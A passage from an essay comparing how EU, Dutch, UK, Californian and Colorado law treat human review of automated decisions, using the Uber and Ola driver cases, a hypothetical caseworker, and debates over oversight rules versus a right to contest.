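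The appeal court gave two main reasons. Uber did not explain how the staff had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. The court also could not point to any examples or numbers of cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. His case shows that human review can count even if the driver still loses his account. It doesn't establish that Article 22 always requires an interview, because the court was judging evidence, and an interview is easy to prove. Uber might still have lost the other drivers' cases if the two employees in Kraków had spent an hour on each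 file but kept no record of their reasoning, and it might have won if they had spent two minutes on each and written convincing notes.

In related claims about automated management, the drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" (WageIndicator). The lower court had already ordered Ola to explain one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognized a right to such an explanation. On appeal, the drivers won most of the information they had asked for. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose which factors they considered and the relative weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies' trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

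But the appeal court limited that right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that the wording of Article 15 can also be read more broadly, as the Austrian data protection authority read it in 2020. Under the Dutch court's reading, the fourth driver's interview helped defeat both his claim to an explanation of the software and his claim under Article 22.

The other drivers won their case but did not get an explanation quickly. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court later found Uber had failed to explain the dismissal of two drivers. The penalty grew by €4,000 for each further day.

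### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, reports in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*.

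The regulator thus treated a temporary block as a separate decision. If a company's software suspends a driver and an employee reviews the case a week later, there may be good human involvement in the final decision but none in the suspension that stopped the driver's income. This could affect other organisations that act first and review later.

Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Because the regulator found no human intervention at all, the appeal may not clarify how much a reviewer must do for the review to be more than token.

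In a collective claim, WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. This raises a harder question because a person could not sensibly review each of those choices in the time a passenger is willing to wait. If the foundation wins, Uber may have to rely on one of the exceptions or redesign the process so that people can contest its results afterwards.

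### Britain: the human step as a condition

Britain copied Article 22 into its own law before leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

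This wording puts the idea of a token reviewer into the statute, but the act also changes what happens when a review fails the test. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone. In Britain it can now generally do so if it tells the person, lets her make representations, and gives her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation with a weak human step may therefore find it easier to admit that the decision is automated and offer those safeguards.

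The act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify. The ICO published guidance under the old law and began revising it after the act passed. According to that guidance, reviewers should weigh the recommendation alongside other factors and must have the authority and competence to go against it, and routine agreement is a warning sign that their involvement isn't meaningful.

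Privacy International has raised this question with the ICO. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review of the Home Office's two tools may in some cases be too weak to count, which would make the decisions solely automated. The complaint predates the new rules, so the ICO may have to apply the old law to the earlier decisions. Under either set of rules, it would need to know what caseworkers do with a recommendation.

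### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

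California's rules on automated decision-making apply to significant decisions about matters such as work, housing, education, lending and healthcare. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to start giving notice before use, explaining decisions on request and letting people opt out. In many cases, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules don't cover public agencies, such as a Californian benefits office.

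An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision. The final version left them out, so a business whose staff meet all three requirements has none of these duties, no matter how heavily they rely on the tool.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower act that applies from 1 January 2027. Both versions cover tools that influence an important decision, even if a person makes it. Under the new act, someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation, the correction of wrong data, and meaningful human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Companies and the state's attorney general will probably disagree about how much review is commercially reasonable.

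### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

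A provider can satisfy much of Article 14 by building a good interface and writing clear instructions. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding definition, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, oversight by a well-trained person with an excellent interface could still be ineffective.

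Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most types of high-risk use, including recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring, and applies even if a person made the final decision. This fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised in 2023, when the Commission's draft had no such right. But Article 86 doesn't include a right to a new decision.

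An EU amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR by making clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

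### Two minutes, a score and a power to reject

Suppose Nora is a caseworker at a private staffing agency. Software scores each applicant from 1 to 100 and recommends turning away anyone below 40. Nora sees the score and the recommendation but not the reasons for them. She is allowed to reject the recommendation, and her manager expects her to spend two minutes on each file, or 240 files in an eight-hour day. The table applies each law as if it were already in force where Nora works.

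| Law | Does her review count? | What a rejected applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not | A claim that the decision was unlawful unless an exception applies, and an explanation |
| UK act | Probably not | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |
| California's rules | No, if she looks only at the score | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
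| Colorado's new act | The act can apply either way | An explanation, correction of data, and further human review if commercially reasonable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The right applies either way | An explanation of the score's role and the main elements of the decision |

Nora's formal power to reject satisfies the requirement of authority in every test. The missing reasons are a bigger problem, because she can hardly weigh a score of 37 without knowing whether it reflects a gap in employment or a postcode. California's test would be the easiest to apply, because it expressly requires her to review other relevant information. If she opens the CV, the agency can argue that she has done so, and a court would have to decide whether two minutes is long enough to analyse it.

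Under the GDPR, the agency would probably lose if its only evidence were the sentence in its manual that gives Nora the power to reject. It would be in a better position than Uber if it could produce 30 files from last month in which she had spotted a mistake, phoned the applicant and changed the result.

Suppose the agency gives Nora 15 minutes, the CV and the main reasons for each score. Her review would probably count, and applicants would get better decisions. But on the Dutch reading, an applicant in the EU could no longer demand an explanation under Article 15 or contest the decision under Article 22, even if Nora made a bad mistake in that case. Under SCHUFA, the applicant might keep those rights if the score still determined the outcome in nearly every case. Otherwise, the applicant would have to wait for Article 86 to apply or rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

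### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments accept risky algorithms partly because a human will oversee them.
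2. This protects people only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. They defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and add biases of their own.
4. The policies therefore don't deliver the protection they promise.
5. They still make the tools look safe, and they move the blame for failures from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

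He concludes that oversight rules legitimise tools that governments should fix or not use at all.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Allegheny County's workers caught many scores that were too low, and about one in ten of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study beat the algorithm, although the premise holds up well for the other 90%. Green's argument still works if governments write the rule without knowing whether their own staff can oversee a tool, so he doesn't need to claim that nobody can.

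The step to the fourth premise also needs care, because poor protection can be better than none. Michigan's investigators probably prevented some of the wrong fraud findings that the computer would have made alone. Green could reply that the agency still had to reverse 44% of the findings its investigators handled, and that it should have stopped if it knew about the errors.

I would expect the legitimising effect in the fifth premise to vary from case to case.

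Michigan's software and Australia's Robodebt scheme both began with little or no human review, so governments don't always need an oversight rule to launch a bad tool. Green mainly examines what policies contain, which can't show how many tools governments would have dropped without those policies. Oversight rules can also work against an organisation. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because Article 22 let them ask what the reviewers had done, but that took years, and the drivers were without their accounts in the meantime.

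### Proof before deployment

Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof from the person harmed by a tool to the agency that wants to use it. Before using the tool, the agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject the tool.

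For Nora's desk, the test might use closed files with known mistakes. If she corrected few of the mistakes in two minutes, the operator would have to give her more time, change the tool or stop using it. None of the laws in the table requires such a result before a tool goes into use.

One objection is that the old process never had to pass such a test. Caseworkers without software also make mistakes, and a demanding standard for new tools could keep a worse process in place. The test should therefore compare the tool and its reviewers with the existing process, not with perfection. Another objection is that reviewers may do better in a trial, when they know someone is watching.

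A certificate can also become outdated. HM Revenue & Customs changed the staffing and order of its Child Benefit checks after the pilot, so a certificate based on the pilot would have described a process that no longer existed. Any approval would therefore have to lapse when the agency changes the staffing, the time per case or the order of the checks.

### A right to contest the decision

Other scholars would start with the person affected by the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant AI decisions, and that lawmakers can learn from existing procedures, such as those for disputing a credit-card charge. Such a right concerns the result, so a company couldn't remove it by hiring a reviewer like Nora, and it doesn't have to depend on whether she had two minutes or 15.

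Contesting a decision also brings in information that neither the tool nor the reviewer has. For example, an applicant knows that she spent the gap in her CV caring for her father, and she has a stronger motive to point this out than a reviewer with 239 other files that day. To use this information, she needs to know that a score played a part and why it was low. She also needs someone who can change the result and hasn't already decided against her. Metikoš also links explanation to the ability to contest a decision, as the CJEU later did.

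Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest only automated decisions, and it doesn't specify who must hear the challenge, how quickly, or what happens to the person in the meantime. The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms by letting users complain about a moderation decision whether software or a person made it.

Hearing challenges in full need not take much more time than briefly reviewing every decision. Suppose Nora's agency turns away 10,000 people a year. Spending two minutes on each case takes 333 hours. If 5% of those people contested the decision and each challenge took an hour, the agency would need 500 hours, and those 500 people would get a proper hearing. The other 9,500 would not benefit, though some would have had a good case.

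The main objection to relying on people to contest decisions is that many don't. Very few patients seem to appeal denials by Cigna or UnitedHealth. People who are ill, frightened of the agency or unable to read its letters are the least likely to object, and a wrong decision may hurt them most. An agency could help those who never object by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions. A successful challenge may also leave the tool unchanged, unless the agency has something like Meta's appeals circuit breaker.

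Green's proposal and a right to contest address different failures. Requiring proof before deployment could have stopped Michigan from charging thousands of people with fraud on the basis of unanswered questionnaires. Even with such proof, somebody would still have had to ask a particular Uber driver to find out whether he had committed fraud.
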